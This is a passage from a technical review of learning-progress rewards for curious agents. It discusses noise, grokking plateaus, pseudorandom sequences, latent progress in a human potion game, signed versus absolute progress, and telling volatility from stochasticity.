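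Both methods assume that tasks with similar settings improve together. This is reasonable for obstacle heights, where a slightly taller obstacle is slightly harder. It fails when a small change in the description makes a task impossible.

### Predicting progress on related goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) studied an agent with goals of that kind. The agent is a small language model that learns by trial and error in a text game called Little-Zoo. To grow a lion, it must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to a baby lion. The same instruction is impossible to carry out if the scene contains no water. In total, 80% of the goals were impossible, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

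Gaven and colleagues point out that fixed groups of goals don't account for the effect of practice in one group on performance in another, and can hide differences within a group. Keeping a separate record for each goal avoids the second problem but needs far too much data. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 practice attempts, an agent that chose evenly would try each goal 20 times, far fewer than the 100 most recent results that the per-goal method they tested stores for each. Retesting every goal would capture the effects of practice elsewhere, but testing all the goals once after every 1,000 attempts would take 25 times as many attempts as the practice itself.

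MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the probability of success from the text of the goal and the scene. It learns from the latest 5,000 attempts on all goals, and the agent keeps older versions of it. Progress on a goal g is

|C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

where C_now and C_old are the success probabilities that the current and older versions predict. Each attempt changes the predictions for similar goals too, so the agent can estimate progress on a goal it has never tried. The agent chooses goals in proportion to this estimate, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20%.

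MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-made groups to reach a 90% success rate in all four categories of possible goals. On new goals, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the per-goal method, which assumes a success rate of zero until it has data. A method with expert-made groups had a slightly lower error, 0.09, and learned faster. But the experts had put all the impossible goals in a separate group, so the agent could quickly discard them. Gaven and colleagues say the grouped methods would have failed completely if each group had also contained its impossible goals, which is the dilution problem described above.

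A shared predictor should also help when new sources of noise keep appearing. If it classifies a new source as another coin, it can predict a 50% success rate from the start, so the agent measures no initial progress. The Little-Zoo experiment shows that the agent can learn to avoid many impossible goals, including unfamiliar ones. It can't show that the agent would ignore random goals, because Little-Zoo is deterministic and its impossible goals always fail.

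MAGELLAN assumes that its language model can learn from the text of goals which ones belong together. The model's internal representations of the goals showed no clear grouping before training, but afterward they formed clusters that matched the categories, with impossible goals set apart. Freezing the language model gave poor results, so the useful grouping came largely from experience in the game. The model also grouped a few achievable carnivore goals with the impossible ones. Sharing data between goals can lead an agent to neglect a goal it could learn because that goal resembles many it cannot.

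### When one task helps another

Tasks can be related without being similar. For example, learning to collect wood can make it possible to learn to build a table. Pappalardo and colleagues show that always practising the task with the highest expected progress is the best policy under three conditions: all tasks matter equally, practising one does not immediately affect performance in the others, and practising it does not change how much the learner can gain from later practice. Training a single neural network on many tasks will usually violate at least the second condition.

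In their method, described earlier, the language model gives its judgments about related tasks only once, before training begins. For each task, the method adds up the importance of the unsolved tasks that it could help with, giving less weight to indirect help. The priority of a task is then

estimated progress × (own importance + α × value of the tasks it helps)

where α sets how much helping other tasks counts. This brought the largest gains when the agent had a single target goal. When all goals counted equally, the gains were modest for an agent that could use only basic actions, and larger for one that could reuse whole behaviours it had already learned.

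The formula also affects how much attention the agent gives to noise. If the agent has one target and a coin helps with nothing, both terms in the brackets are zero for the coin, so its priority is zero however much its estimated progress fluctuates. If all tasks count equally, the coin has importance of its own, and chance fluctuations in its estimated progress can still attract the agent.

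## Slow learning that looks like noise

Chance fluctuations can keep an agent at a coin from which it can learn nothing. A progress reward can also lead the agent to drop a task it could learn, because practice has not yet produced a visible gain. The combination lock among the four activities is the simplest case.

Suppose the lock has four dials with ten digits each, so only one of 10,000 codes opens it. An agent that never repeats a code finds the right one after about 5,000 attempts on average. Until then, measured progress is zero over any window. In practice the lock looks even less promising than the coin, because the coin's estimated progress is sometimes positive by chance.

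The agent therefore tries the lock only when it chooses at random. If it chooses at random 5% of the time, among ten activities, it tries one code every 200 steps on average, so 5,000 attempts take about a million steps. An agent that can't remember which codes it has tried needs 10,000 attempts on average, or two million steps. An agent that always follows the highest progress estimate may never return to the lock, and so never discover its mistake.

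A short return visit would not reveal the mistake either. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the lock is equally likely to work or to be jammed, in which case no code opens it. After 100 different codes have failed, the probability that the lock works is still 49.7%, and after 5,000 it is one third.

An agent that could see the whole future would also put off the lock, but would eventually learn it. Learning to open it raises the success rate from 0 to 1 over about 5,000 attempts, an average gain of 0.0002 per attempt. The sorting task gives 0.001 per attempt until the agent masters it, and the coin gives nothing. The best plan is therefore to learn sorting first, then the lock, and to ignore the coin. A progress reward correctly puts sorting first, but it doesn't distinguish the lock from the coin.

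### Plateaus in neural networks

Neural networks can also go a long time without visible improvement. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In one run, the task was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the training half was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy there. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

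A progress reward based on the training half would give reward only while the network memorized its answers. Measuring progress on held-out examples, the remedy for memorized noise, works even worse here, because the network's held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and signed progress would be negative throughout. The network that memorizes coin-toss labels, described earlier, produces much the same curves.

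On some operations, the network never generalized within the usual limit of 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues comment that to such a model "the data is effectively random". But anyone who had stopped the division run at step 100,000 could have concluded the same about division. The judgment therefore depends on how long one waits. The division run doesn't prove that the other operations were learnable, because it used different training settings, chosen to show how late generalization can begin.

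*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task that looks even more like a coin toss. Each example is a string of random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is even or odd. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A learner that has found two of the three positions still predicts the label no better than chance, so its results look like coin tosses until it has found all three.

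Most of the networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues prove that the error stays at 49% or above for nearly all of training if the strings are long enough. The networks trained on new examples throughout, so memorization did not cause the delay.

During the plateau, training gradually strengthened the connections from the secret positions. If the networks had been guessing at random, some of the million runs would have found the answer early by luck, and none did. The largest change in any weight since the start of training reflected this growth and distinguished these runs from training on pure noise while the error rate was still flat.

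#### What researchers have found since

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in simpler statistical methods, including linear regression. It is less clear whether an agent could use hidden progress to decide what to practise. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually find a progress measure by reverse-engineering the finished network and then applying what they learned to earlier saved versions. An agent in the middle of a plateau could not use this method because its network is not finished.

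Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, got around this for one family of tasks. Their main example is a table that gives the result of combining any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In 20 runs, every network had memorized its training examples by step 390, but the median run did not generalize until step 64,050, and the slowest took 160,500 steps. The researchers calculated from the table itself which small part of the space of possible internal representations the network needed to use. The networks moved towards that part long before their test accuracy rose. When the researchers confined a network to it from the start, the median time to generalize fell to 150 steps.

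The network was therefore searching and making progress during the delay. But the calculation requires the complete table, which is what the network is supposed to learn. Jeong and colleagues present their method as a tool for studying the delay, not for speeding up training. The method also does not apply to tasks without this kind of algebraic structure.

The plateau also depended on the training method. When Jeong and colleagues trained on small batches instead of the whole training set at every step, the network memorized and generalized at almost the same time. A progress reward could therefore keep one learner on a task and make another abandon it, even though both can learn it.

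A measure that reveals hidden progress on one task can fail on another. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd) and tried two known types of measure. The best warning came only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the test loss began to fall from a plateau that had lasted thousands of epochs. The overall movement of the weights, which is closely related to the measure that worked for Barak and colleagues, levelled off early and gave no warning.

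Lin and Wang did find an earlier sign. They briefly strengthened or weakened weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the network's weights, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. At the start of the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. About 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, the effect became consistent, and the stronger the weight decay, the sooner the network generalized. Testing a single run this way meant restarting training 3,310 times, which takes far more computation than an agent would need to finish the original run.

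### Why no general test can settle the matter

These measures use information from inside the learner. Pseudorandom generators make it hard to tell from the outcomes alone whether a rule produced them. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a common software library, which produces its "random" numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Anyone who has the seed can predict every number.

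A generator is strong if no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Equivalently, no efficient algorithm can guess the generator's next bit noticeably better than chance.

Suppose an efficient test labels sequences either "learnable" or "noise". If it labels 99% of coin-toss sequences "noise", it must do the same for almost exactly 99% of strong pseudorandom sequences. Any larger difference would let the test tell the two apart, which the definition of strong pseudorandomness rules out. So the test must either label many pseudorandom sequences "noise", although a rule generates them, or label many coin-toss sequences "learnable".

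If a pseudorandom generator has a 128-bit seed, a million bits of its output contain at most 128 bits of real uncertainty. Yet a learner without the seed has a log loss of about a million bits, the same as for a million fair coin tosses. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, so finding the right one by trial would take about five billion billion years on average at a trillion attempts per second.

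Unlimited computing time would remove this obstacle, but it would still be hard to prove that a sequence has no rule. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For every formal system of proof, there is some fixed length, and the system can never prove that a particular sequence needs a description longer than that, even though nearly all long sequences do. An agent can confirm that a sequence has a short rule by finding it, but it generally cannot prove that a long sequence has none.

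The argument about strong generators depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that proving they exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

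The argument also concerns sequences designed to hide their rules, and many other sources have rules that are easier to find. Linear congruential generators, an older type of pseudorandom number generator, compute each number from the last by multiplying, adding a constant and taking a remainder. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) shows that networks can learn to predict these numbers, even with multipliers and constants that did not appear in training. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extends this to generators that also scramble their output. After seeing 512 numbers from a new sequence, a single network predicted the next ones with over 90% accuracy. An agent can therefore discover the rules behind many sequences that at first look random, but no efficient test will find all such rules.

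### Leaving a task and coming back

Defenders of progress rewards can accept all this, because they think interest should depend on what the learner can do now. A source it cannot yet predict is therefore worth nothing to it for the moment, whatever rule generates it. Gaven and colleagues see it as a strength that these rewards adapt to the agent's abilities and don't leave it stuck on goals where progress has levelled off. In their text game, an agent that has not yet learned to grow plants and herbivores would waste its time trying to grow a lion. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* makes a similar case for postponing hard examples that look like noise until the network has learned better ways to represent them.

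This reply is right that sorting should come before the lock, and plants before lions. But dropping a task does no lasting harm only if the agent returns to it, and returning takes resources.

If the agent returns to the lock by choosing activities at random, it needs 50,000 random steps, because the lock takes 5,000 attempts and the agent makes just as many random visits to each of the other nine activities. The share of choices made at random affects how long the agent takes to complete these steps, but not their total.

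| Share of random choices | Steps to open the lock, 10 activities | Steps to open the lock, 1,000 activities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 million | 100 million |
| 20% | 250,000 | 25 million |
| 50% | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Random steps in every case | 50,000 | 5 million |

With ten activities, 90% of the random steps go to activities other than the lock. The agent learns nothing from those steps if it has mastered the other activities or they are pure noise.

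An agent can save effort by retesting dropped tasks on a schedule. Suppose it retests each one after 1,000 steps, then after 2,000, 4,000 and so on, making 20 attempts each time. In a million steps, it spends only 200 attempts on each task. If a task becomes learnable because the agent has learned a missing skill elsewhere, the agent will detect this before the total elapsed time has doubled. This schedule suits the lion because it depends on other skills.

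Occasional short tests don't suit the lock, because nothing the agent learns elsewhere makes the code easier to find, and 200 attempts give it only a 2% chance of opening the lock. The networks that Jeong and colleagues trained have a similar problem, because their search advances only while they train on the task. If such a network spent one step in 200 on its table, the median delay of 64,050 steps would become about 13 million, even if its other training did not undo any progress in between, and each short test along the way would show no gain.

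An agent that has made no progress on a task should leave and come back later if it lacks a skill the task requires. If the task only needs more attempts, leaving just postpones the result. Success rates look the same in both cases, so the agent needs other information about the task to tell them apart.

### Latent learning progress

For someone trying codes on a lock, the missing information is how many codes remain. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) point out that each failure brings the solver closer to opening the lock if the number of codes is limited and the solver doesn't repeat any. They call this latent learning progress, and they tested whether people use it when choosing what to learn.

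In the experiment, 175 university students played an online potion-making game. Each of six potions required two or four ingredients in a particular order, chosen from four without repeats. That gives 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one. After a short practice, each participant had 144 trials. In each trial they chose a potion, then its ingredients, and saw a flask fill up if the recipe was right or stay empty if it was wrong. They received course credit for taking part but nothing extra for making potions, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes.

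Molinaro and colleagues measured the distance left to the solution as

1 − (different recipes tried) / (possible recipes)

and set it to zero once the participant had made the potion. For a two-ingredient potion, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.75 after three different failures. The usual progress measure stays close to zero during those failures, because the success rate has not changed.

They then compared five models of how participants chose potions. Every model included the participant's recent success with each potion, and four added something else. The model that added latent progress had an average responsibility of 0.63, which is roughly the share of participants it described best. A model that also included relationships between recipes had 0.22. The model with ordinary learning progress had 0.12, and the other two had 0.04 or less. According to the best model, participants tended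 to choose potions they had rarely made successfully and for which they had already ruled out many recipes.

The result held when the researchers changed the analysis. The latent model's share stayed at 0.66 when they counted a potion as learned only after three successes. It rose to 0.70 when they accounted for a general tendency to repeat the last choice, which could otherwise have been mistaken for an interest in unfinished potions.

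However, a measure of ordinary learning progress with a longer window might have described more people. The model measured it as the change in the gap between result and expectation from one attempt to the next. A first success therefore counted as a gain, but a second counted as a loss because the participant now expected it. The game was also designed to make the two signals differ, so the result doesn't show how people choose among tasks on which they improve gradually. *Guiding Curiosity* also found only a weak correlation between improvement and information gain in 56 young children exploring new toys.

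The latent measure also assumes that participants remember every recipe they have tried. Someone who never repeats a recipe needs 6.5 attempts on average to find the right one among 12 and 12.5 to find it among 24, while someone who guesses without remembering needs 12 and 24. For two potions whose recipes had nothing in common with those of the other available potions, participants needed 13.2 and 22.1 attempts. Some participants chose ingredients with no clear plan, which raises these averages, but the typical participant probably still ruled out recipes less efficiently than the formula assumes.

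Many participants tested recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, so they had to remember only the last recipe. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave the same game to five language models, and none showed this habit to the same extent. Most of the models either kept returning to a potion they had already solved or performed poorly.

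#### Why the set of answers must be finite

The formula divides by the number of possible recipes, so the solver has to know that number. If the lock might have four dials or forty, a hundred failures could be 1% of the search or almost none of it. Each failure must also rule out the recipe tried. If the right recipe worked only half the time, one failure would make a recipe less likely to be the right one but not rule it out, and the count of recipes tried would overstate the progress.

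The solver must also know that an answer exists. On a jammed lock, each failed code still counts as progress, so the measure would keep the agent dialling until it had tried all 10,000 codes. A coin causes the same problem if the agent assumes that some rule determines the tosses. Suppose it lists 10,000 rules, each of which predicts every toss. Each toss eliminates about half of the remaining rules, so after about 13 tosses only one or so is left and the agent appears to be close to the answer. A few tosses later, none are left. If the agent then writes a longer list, the apparent progress starts again. A list a thousand times longer lasts only about ten more tosses, but an agent that can always think of more rules will never run out of latent progress on pure noise.

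Information gain is a more general way to count the answers ruled out. It handles unreliable feedback because it uses probabilities, and it can include the hypotheses that the lock is jammed or the coin is random. An agent that knows the lock works expects about 0.0015 bits of information from the next code it tries. A new coin gives less than that per toss after about 490 tosses, so an agent rewarded for information gain would then switch from the coin to the lock. The agent still has to start with a list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

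In the 2024 paper, Molinaro and colleagues describe their formula as simple and specific to the task, and say a general definition is still needed.

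## Changing environments and the choice between signed and absolute progress

An agent that searches for a lock's code by ruling out codes needs the code to stay the same. If the owner resets it halfway through, the codes already tried become possible again, and the agent's apparent progress is lost. The cancellation argument also depends on stability. Subtracting the learner's current error from its earlier error removes irreducible noise only if the amount of noise was the same both times.

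Suppose a source's probabilities change from q₀ to q₁ between the two measurements, while the learner's predictions go from p₀ to p₁. In log loss, the progress is then

[H(q₀) − H(q₁)] + [D(q₀‖p₀) − D(q₁‖p₁)]

The difference in entropy, H, reflects only the change in noise. The difference in reducible error, D, measures the learner against the old truth and then against the new one, so it can be negative even if the learner learned from every outcome.

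A drop in noise therefore looks like learning. If a number scatters around a fixed average and its variance drops from 1 to 0.5, the expected squared error of a learner that already knows the average also drops from 1 to 0.5. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 without learning anything. If the noise keeps switching between the two levels, signed rewards cancel over each cycle, but clipped rewards add up to 0.5 per cycle and absolute rewards to 1, for as long as the switching continues. This has the same effect as walking between the television and the blank wall, but the agent doesn't have to move.

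When the rules change, the reward is wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose an unrelated rule replaces the old one after the agent has mastered the sorting task. The error rate jumps from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 0.1 every 100 attempts, as it did the first time. With windows of 100 attempts, the average estimates are as follows.

| Attempts since the change | Error, latest window | Error, earlier window | Signed progress | Absolute progress |
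|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 180 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The learner improves throughout, yet signed progress stays negative for about 180 attempts. Until then, an agent that follows signed progress visits the task only when it chooses tasks at random. If that happens once in 200 steps, as in the lock example, signed progress takes about 36,000 steps to turn positive. Absolute progress reaches 0.10, the level of a new task that the agent is learning, after about 20 attempts, or 4,000 steps. But it also passes through zero around the 180th attempt, when the two windows have the same average, and an agent that always follows the highest estimate may leave the task then.

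### Replacing visit counts with progress

Lopes, Lang and colleagues tried to handle such changes in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012) by building progress into two exploration methods with mathematical guarantees. In their original form, both methods measure knowledge by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. R-MAX treats an action as giving the maximum reward until the agent has tried it m times, then uses the agent's own estimates. The Bayesian exploration bonus, or BEB, adds β/(1 + c) to the reward of an action the agent has tried c times, where β is a constant.

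Counting tries works if every try teaches the agent something and the world never changes, but the number of tries required can be impractically large. Lopes and colleagues calculate that, for a world of ten states and five actions, cautious settings require more than a million tries of each action in each state.

They replaced the count with an estimate of how much the latest tries improved the agent's model. For each action in each state, the agent keeps the list D of states that followed. It computes the leave-one-out error described earlier, written CV(D), using log loss. The progress estimate is

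ζ̂ = CV(D without its last k outcomes) − CV(D)

with k set to 10 in the experiments. Because a few outcomes make a noisy estimate, the agent adds a safety margin:

ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν

where ν is the variance of the individual leave-one-out losses and α sets the size of the margin. The new version of R-MAX pays the maximum reward while ζ is at or above a threshold. The new version of BEB pays a bonus of

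β / (1 + 1/√ζ)

In an unchanging environment, ζ̂ shrinks on average as 1/n² after n tries. Without the margin, 1/√ζ would therefore grow in proportion to n and serve as the count.

For the R-MAX version, Lopes and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee still holds: with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best possible policy grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof shows that an action whose ζ falls below a small enough threshold has an accurate model. They present the guarantee as a sanity check because it assumes a finite world with fixed rules, and they designed the method for worlds that lack these properties.

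#### A margin that does not shrink

The proof also requires ζ to fall below the threshold eventually. With the margin as printed, it may never do so, because ν is the variance of single losses, which does not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose an action leads to state A 90% of the time and to state B otherwise. If the learner knows these odds, the standard deviation of its loss is 0.66 nats, as for the 90/10 coin described earlier, however many times it tries the action. ζ̂ goes to zero, but ζ settles at 0.66α.

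If the R-MAX threshold is lower than that, the agent treats the action as unknown forever. If the designer raises the threshold, predictable actions, whose margin is close to zero, count as known while their models may still be improving quickly. In the BEB version with α equal to 1, the bonus for this action settles at 0.45β, about what the original method gives an action after 1.2 tries. With α equal to 0.1, it settles at about the original bonus after four tries. The bonus therefore persists on some noisy states but not all. For example, a learner predicting a fair coin has the same loss on every toss, so the margin vanishes.

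The simplest fix is to divide ν by the number of outcomes before taking the square root. This gives the standard error of an average if the losses are independent. The margin for the 90/10 action would then be 0.066α after 100 tries and 0.0066α after 10,000.

#### Three experiments and a partial replication

Lopes and colleagues tested the methods in a world with 25 states and five actions. One goal state gave a reward of 1, and several states gave a penalty of 0.1. Some states had noisy transitions, and the best route to the goal avoided them. The agent returned to the start every 30 steps, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

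In the first experiment, the original methods had correct information about how noisy each state was. The progress versions reached the best policy without this information, in only moderately more steps. In the second, the researchers gave the original methods wrong information, and they failed to find the best policy because they explored some states for too long and others too little. The progress versions still found it. In the third, after 900 steps, the researchers permuted the transitions of one state on the best route. The original methods never recovered, since their counts still marked the state as known, while the progress versions explored again and recovered.

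The score in these experiments was the reward that the best policy for the agent's learned model would earn in the real environment, so it did not count the reward an agent gave up while exploring. An agent that kept visiting noisy states because of the margin would not have scored lower for it, and in the third experiment the extra visits may have helped it notice the change.

It is also unclear how the progress versions detected the change, because the paper gives two expressions for ζ̂ and treats them as approximately equal. The expression above compares the error on the older outcomes with the error on all of them. The alternative tests the old and new models on the same complete list. Suppose the 90/10 action has led to A 90 times and to B 10 times when its odds reverse, and the next ten tries lead to A once and to B nine times. The first expression gives −0.13 nats, since the list has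 become harder to predict. The alternative gives +0.02, which counts as progress, since the new model fits the full list better than the old one.

The margin does not reliably compensate for the negative progress estimate. For the 90/10 action, √ν falls from 0.69 to 0.61 after those ten tries. For an action that had always led to A and now always leads to B, √ν rises from zero to about 0.66, and the margin then outweighs the negative progress estimate if α is larger than about 0.5.

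The description of the noisy states has a similar problem. Lopes and colleagues drew transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities, with parameter 0.1 for the noisy states and 1 for the ordinary states. A smaller parameter concentrates the probability on fewer outcomes. If all 25 states are possible destinations, two tries of the same action lead to the same state 31% of the time with parameter 0.1 and 8% with parameter 1. Taken literally, these settings make the noisy states more predictable than the ordinary ones.

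Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024), in *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, reproduced the 2012 results only in part, which they attribute to information missing from the published protocol. They tested several interpretations of the text and tuned the parameters separately for each to maximize the chance of reproducing the original figures. The 2012 results therefore show that a progress signal can respond to a change that visit counts miss, but they are weak evidence for any particular formula.

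### The dispute over the sign

Psychologists have since disagreed about whether learning progress in people should be signed or absolute. In a 2024 review of research on curiosity, Poli and colleagues described learning progress as the fall in prediction error over time, so rising error makes progress negative and drives the learner away. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, replied that exploration should increase when errors rise, because the task may have changed or the agent may have begun to forget it.

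Neural networks often forget, because training on one task changes parameters that other tasks use. The error on a neglected task then rises even though the environment stays the same. Signed progress on that task becomes negative, so the agent avoids a skill it could recover.

Whether this is a flaw in the reward or in the chooser depends on how the chooser uses the reward. Suppose forgetting has raised the error on the sorting task from 0 to 0.5. Under signed progress, the agent receives a total reward of -0.5 as its visits reveal the loss, then +0.5 as it relearns the rule. A chooser that could plan the next few hundred attempts would therefore return to the task. The simple chooser described earlier instead assumes that recent progress will continue, which is reasonable on a smooth learning curve but wrong just after a collapse. Absolute progress corrects this forecast because any large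 change counts as a sign that there is something to gain.

In *The Curious U*, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) compare three formal theories of curiosity, including the learning-progress theory, and find that all three aim to maximize total competence across many tasks in a limited time. By that standard, the best task is the one where the next hour of practice will help most. Past progress, whether positive or negative, matters only as evidence of how much that hour will help.

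A chooser with more information might not need the absolute value of progress. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that exploration bonuses change as the agent learns, so its rewards shift even in a fixed environment. Exploration improved when they let the agent observe the quantities that determine its bonus, such as how often it has visited each state. They did not test progress rewards, for which the corresponding information would include the current error and the lowest past error on each task. A chooser could learn from these errors that a lost skill is worth recovering.

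#### The human evidence for absolute progress

Chartouny and colleagues also argue that absolute progress describes people better than signed progress does. They cite an experiment by Collins and Koechlin in which exploratory responses rose from 5% in a stable period to 40% three or four trials after the task changed, then slowly returned to 5%. This shows that people explore more when their errors increase. But an exploratory response in that experiment was an attempt at a different answer within the task, not a choice to keep doing the task over another activity. Signed progress predicts what people choose to practise, so the result does not directly contradict it. A reward for surprise would also predict the rise.

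Direct evidence for absolute progress comes from a 2023 study by Sayalı, Heling and Cools, in which people did sums of varying difficulty. The absolute difference in the percentage of correct answers explained behaviour and changes in pupil size significantly better than the signed difference did. But absolute progress also rewards noise. When nobody is learning, it is largest for sums that people get right about half the time. Between two windows of ten answers each, chance alone produces an average absolute change of 18 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, and 10 points at 90%. People who like moderately difficult sums could therefore appear to follow absolute progress.

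Chartouny and colleagues conclude that learning progress has no canonical formula, and they call for experiments that compare the existing measures on the same task. Researchers have used falls in prediction error, absolute changes in accuracy or competence, and changes in the precision of an internal model. The most informative task for comparing signed and absolute progress would include both a rule that changes and a source of constant noise, since absolute progress helps with the changed rule but does harm with the noise.

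### Telling changing rules from constant randomness

An agent could use absolute progress safely if it knew whether an error came from a change in the environment or from noise. This is often easy to tell for tasks it has mastered. If a learner normally errs once in a hundred attempts, the probability of it making five or more errors in ten attempts by chance is about two in a hundred million. But when a learner predicts a fair coin, its error counts in two windows of ten tosses differ by at least four about 12% of the time. An agent can therefore divide each change in error by the change it would expect from noise alone and ignore small ratios.

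The problem is harder when the source was never very predictable. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, study a learner that tracks a hidden value, such as the average reward from an action, through noisy observations. The value moves by a random amount on each trial, with variance v, which they call volatility. Each observation also misses the value by a random amount, with variance s, which they call stochasticity. If the learner knows both variances, the best method is the Kalman filter:

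learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

where w is the learner's uncertainty about the value after the previous observation.

Volatility raises the learning rate because old observations go out of date, while stochasticity lowers it because each new observation is less reliable. A learner should therefore update more or less after a surprising outcome, depending on which of the two caused it. A learner that does not know the two variances has to infer them, even though both make the observations more variable.

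The order of the observations helps a learner tell drift from noise. After a real move, the next observations stay near the new value, but after a random miss they return to the old one. If v is the variance of the drift per trial and s is the variance of the noise, the jumps from one observation to the next have variance v + 2s, and neighbouring jumps have correlation −s/(v + 2s). A slow drift with heavy noise (v = 4, s = 64) and a fast drift with light noise (v = 100, s = 16) both produce jumps with a variance of 132, but the correlation is −0.48 in the first case and −0.12 in the second. The sampling error of a correlation over 20 trials is about 0.2, so the learner needs a fairly long record to be sure.

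Piray and Daw's model infers both variances, stochasticity and volatility, at once by keeping many estimates of them and giving more weight to those that fit the observations. When they disabled its inference of stochasticity, the model treated noise as change and learned faster when the noise increased. When they disabled its inference of volatility, it treated change as noise and learned more slowly when the value moved faster.

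The intact model also reconciles two results from animal conditioning. Rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone learned faster about a stronger shock if the experimenters had just omitted the shock on a few trials. But animals rewarded only some of the time after a cue are slower to notice when the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The model treats a few omissions after a stable period as a sign of change, and scattered omissions from the start as noise.

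#### How well people do it

*Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (Piray and Daw, 2024) tested whether people can separate the two. In an online game, 223 participants moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a bird they could not see. They knew from the instructions that the bird moved and that wind blew the bags off course, but not by how much. The four blocks combined slow or fast movement with light or heavy wind. An ideal Kalman filter would settle at these learning rates.

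| | Light wind (s = 16) | Heavy wind (s = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow bird (v = 4) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Fast bird (v = 49) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

On average, participants learned faster when the bird moved more, and they learned more slowly when the wind was stronger, as they should. They generally learned faster than the ideal, especially with slow birds, which suggests that they mistook some of the wind's effect for the bird's own movement. But individuals varied a lot. Almost 30% raised their learning rate when the wind increased, and 35% lowered it when the bird moved more.

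In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) gave the same game to 2,532 people. Under strict criteria, 526 of them responded strongly to both kinds of variation in the right direction, 349 treated noise as change, 315 treated change as noise, and 1,342 fit none of these groups. Those who treated noise as change had slightly more symptoms of anxiety and depression than those who treated change as noise.

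*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports weaker abilities in a different game. Pulcu and Browning asked 70 people to choose repeatedly between two shapes that differed in how much money they won and lost. They varied both the noise and the speed of change, and designed some blocks so that the amounts covered a similar range whether noise or change caused the variation. Participants learned faster when the amounts changed faster, but did not consistently learn more slowly when the amounts became noisier. When change was slow, extra noise made them learn faster. A model that inferred the variance of both the noise and the change reproduced this pattern once its representation of each was made coarse.

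The bird game probably made the distinction easier, because players were told about the two sources in advance and each prediction was recorded directly. In both studies people responded to change, but many misread noise. Someone who mistakes noise for change has a reason to keep watching a random source, because each surprise seems to show that the rules have changed and there is something new to learn.

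#### A value that never stops moving

Signed and absolute progress can also both be zero on a drifting source that needs constant attention. For the fast bird in light wind, the ideal learner's squared error averages about 78 on every trial, so its progress is zero, just as it is on a coin, which deserves no attention. But the learner has to keep updating its estimate to hold the error there. If it stopped, the expected error would grow by 49 with each further trial.

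Information gain has the opposite effect if the hidden position counts as part of what the learner wants to know. Each observation then provides about 0.8 nats about the bird's position, and this amount never declines. An agent that has to catch the bags should keep watching, but an agent with no use for them would keep watching without benefit, as it would with a noisy television.

### Testing old and new learners on the same outcomes

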